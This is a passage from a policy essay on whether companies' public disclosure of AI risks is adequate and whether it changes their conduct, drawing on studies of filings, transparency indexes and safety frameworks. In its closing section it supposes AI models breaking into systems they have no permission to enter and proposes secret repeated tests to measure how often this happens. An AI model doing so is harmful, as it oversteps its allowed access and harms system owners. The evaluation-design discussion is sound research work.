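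Far fewer companies mention what AI might do to other people. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any of 24 risks, such as discrimination, fraud and misalignment. Among the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of these risks. Among the 1,000 largest, an estimated 62 per cent acknowledged none. A language model did the first coding and people checked every result. The researchers emailed the companies to ask for corrections, but only 16 replied, so the study may have missed some documents.

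This is compatible with the higher figure for annual reports. A bank that warns shareholders that competitors with better AI may overtake it has mentioned an AI risk, but not one of the 24 on the list. The list also omits the loss of a chip supplier or cloud provider, so a company could acknowledge every risk on it without mentioning its dependence on either.

*Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, a review by Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell for Partnership on AI, covers the formal reports of 25 technology companies and 25 others. Of these companies, 84 per cent discussed the risk of breaking laws or incurring liability, but only 20 per cent discussed risks or opportunities from their suppliers' use of AI. The reports contained no quantitative metrics and didn't formally disclose the risks of specific models. The reviewers counted borderline cases as disclosures, so the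 true coverage may be lower.

Strauss and colleagues found that, of the AI-related event filings they could classify, two thirds were positive, 18 per cent negative and 15 per cent neutral. This is weak evidence about the biggest companies, because Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google together made only 56 of the 7,856 filings, or 0.7 per cent.

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores frontier developers out of 100 on what they publish about their models. The average in the December 2025 edition was 40, down from 58 the year before, though new indicators and newly included companies may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training compute was among the subjects developers disclosed least about. The index's compute indicators mainly cover the resources used to build a model, so even a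 perfect score wouldn't show how long a developer could operate without its main chip supplier.

The other assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored 12 developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A developer that matched the best score on each criterion would reach 54 per cent, three times the median. At least one company has already made each of the promises this would require, so developers can't easily claim that such promises are impractical.

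The scores depend on judgement, and the benchmark is deliberately demanding. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the United Arab Emirates company that came third. They also scored a policy that Anthropic has since replaced. But some results don't depend on fine distinctions. No developer scored above 10 per cent for committing to look for kinds of risk nobody had identified yet, and all scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept.

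All of these studies measure words. The table shows how a company could get a better result from each without making anyone safer.

| Assessment | What it measures | A way to improve without changing conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | Whether the risk factors mention AI | Add a sentence |
| Saeri and colleagues | How many of 24 risks a company acknowledges | Name more of them |
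| Allison-Hope and colleagues | Whether formal reports cover a topic | Move a paragraph from the website into the report |
| Strauss and colleagues | The tone of event filings | Announce fewer deals |
| Transparency Index | What developers publish about their models | Publish facts already on file |
| Stelling and colleagues | What safety frameworks promise | Write "will" instead of "may" |

A bad score doesn't prove bad conduct either, because a careful company may say little in public. Stelling and colleagues mention one case where a company's conduct can be compared with what it published. xAI's framework committed it to sharing test results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the equivalent of a system card. A draft of the framework had set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, left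 the thresholds out. xAI may have had other reasons for the change, but readers who had relied on the draft would have been misled.

### The case for disclosure

Supporters of disclosure expect it to improve how companies manage themselves, because managers attend to what they measure. The British emissions study and the mine safety research support this, but only for figures that meet conditions like those of Hombach and Sellhorn. Only some of the items a frontier developer might report would meet those conditions.

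| Item | Can readers compare it? | Can the developer improve it? | Who might react to a bad figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins by its models into other people's systems | Yes, if all developers search their logs in the same way | Yes | Victims, customers, regulators |
| Share of computing capacity from the largest supplier | Yes | Yes, over a few years | Investors and large customers |
| Share of chips from one foundry | Yes, if suppliers answer | Hardly, while TSMC makes nearly all of them | Governments |
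| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | No, since each developer estimates it differently | Partly | Almost everyone, which tempts the developer to choose a low figure |

Dan Firger, a climate-finance adviser, argues in ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors* that AI has no universally accepted metric like greenhouse gas emissions for investors to organise around. He is right about AI as a whole, but the mine safety rule worked with a few simple counts, and a count of break-ins could work for one kind of harm. Developers would have to publish that count with the share of runs they had searched.

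Disclosure should also help investors and insurers. In Britain, investors did use the emissions figures. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* reports that after the law, shares in companies with low emissions for their industry did better than expected, while shares in high emitters did worse. In a 2022 TCFD survey, asset managers said their main difficulty in climate reporting was insufficient information from companies.

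Current AI reports would be of little use to an insurer, which needs to know how often losses happen and how large they are. Suppose a certain kind of accident costs $500 million. If it happens once in 50 years, the insurer has to charge at least

$500 million ÷ 50 = $10 million a year

If the developer's reports are compatible with a loss anywhere from once in 500 years to once in 10, the right premium could be anywhere from $1 million to $50 million. Nobody can narrow that range using reports without numbers. A few years of consistent incident counts would help insurers price common accidents, but not catastrophes that have never happened.

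The argument that voluntary reporting prepares for law has the best support, from both the TCFD's list and the SEC's guidance on cyber risk. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that companies disclosed more about cyber risk after the SEC issued its guidance, but that researchers disagree about whether the disclosures improved. AI developers published safety frameworks voluntarily, and California and the EU then wrote such frameworks into their rules. The frameworks' vagueness carried over into those rules. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. For example, a developer can hardly violate a commitment that it "may consider" a pause.

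### The case against it

Critics say that companies will fill their reports with boilerplate, and so far most of the AI evidence supports them. Asking every company the same questions only partly solves the problem. Saeri and colleagues report that 24 organisations used the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework in its first round, and that reviewers found the answers general, uneven in scope and hard to compare. Version 2.0, released in May 2026, has more structured questions, with separate ones for model developers. But a company can still complete it without naming the AI risks it faces or saying which safeguard addresses which risk. Saeri and colleagues also found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some measure against AI risks, but rarely linked it to a particular risk.

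Selective reporting is the more serious problem for catastrophic risk. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only two acknowledged the risk of misalignment. None of the 100 mentioned developers racing each other at the expense of safety, although the 272 experts in a survey by Saeri and colleagues rated this among the most severe risks. The sample contained only listed companies, so it excluded OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Anthropic's prospectus warns about misalignment and extinction, which suggests that the developers most focused on safety would have acknowledged more of these risks.

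Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts had rated their industry as more vulnerable to it. Each extra point on the experts' five-point scale went with a 7.4-percentage-point rise in the chance that a company acknowledged the risk. Companies seem to notice dangers to their own industry more readily than dangers to everyone. Saeri and colleagues propose a common core of risks for all large companies, with additions for each industry and for each role, such as developing models. This would stop a developer from covering only the risks it is comfortable discussing, but the developer could still write nothing of substance about each one.

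Firger draws a different lesson from climate reporting, which is that AI disclosure should be based on what matters to investors. He thinks climate frameworks provoked a political backlash partly because they moved beyond financial risk into wider social questions. Following his advice might make a framework easier to pass, but the framework would leave out most of the harm in a catastrophe, so one for frontier developers has to accept some of the political risk he describes.

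The remaining objection is that disclosure takes the place of stronger rules. None of these studies tests this, and the answer depends on what a legislature would otherwise have done. California's governor had already vetoed a bill with mandatory audits before he signed the disclosure law, so the alternative may have been no law. New York supports the objection better, because its legislature gave up a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models to get the governor's signature. The conflict minerals law shows how little a pure reporting duty can require. Kavanagh notes that a company faces no penalty if it discovers that its purchases supported the conflict, as long as it reports this.

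But disclosure can also lead to stronger rules, as it did in cybersecurity, and Illinois combined disclosure with audits from the start. The objection is a good reason not to treat a reporting law as final, but a weak reason to reject one when nothing stronger can pass.

### How to find out for AI

To learn whether disclosure changes what AI developers do, researchers need a measure that doesn't come from the companies' own reports. If a developer reports twice as many incidents after a law takes effect, its models may be causing more incidents or its staff may be detecting more of them. Downar and colleagues avoided this problem because the EU's register recorded each plant's emissions the same way before and after the British law.

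Outside evaluators could create something similar by running the same test on every developer's models each year, such as one that tempts a model to break into a system it has no permission to enter. The test would need many runs. If models break in during 2 per cent of runs and disclosure reduces this by 8 per cent, as it did British emissions, the rate falls only to 1.84 per cent. Evaluators would need about 115,000 runs before the law and as many after it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that change at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That many runs would be impractical with human subjects, but OpenAI's review of its old logs covered billions.

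The evaluators would also need a comparison group of developers the laws don't cover, because newer models may behave better or worse for reasons unrelated to any law. Finding this group is harder, since the state laws cover nearly all the large American developers. Developers below the revenue threshold or outside the United States could be used, but they differ in many other ways, and with so few companies one unusual developer could distort the result. The evaluators would have to keep the test secret so that nobody could train a model to pass it. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, so anyone who wants to measure their effect has to collect the first results in 2027.
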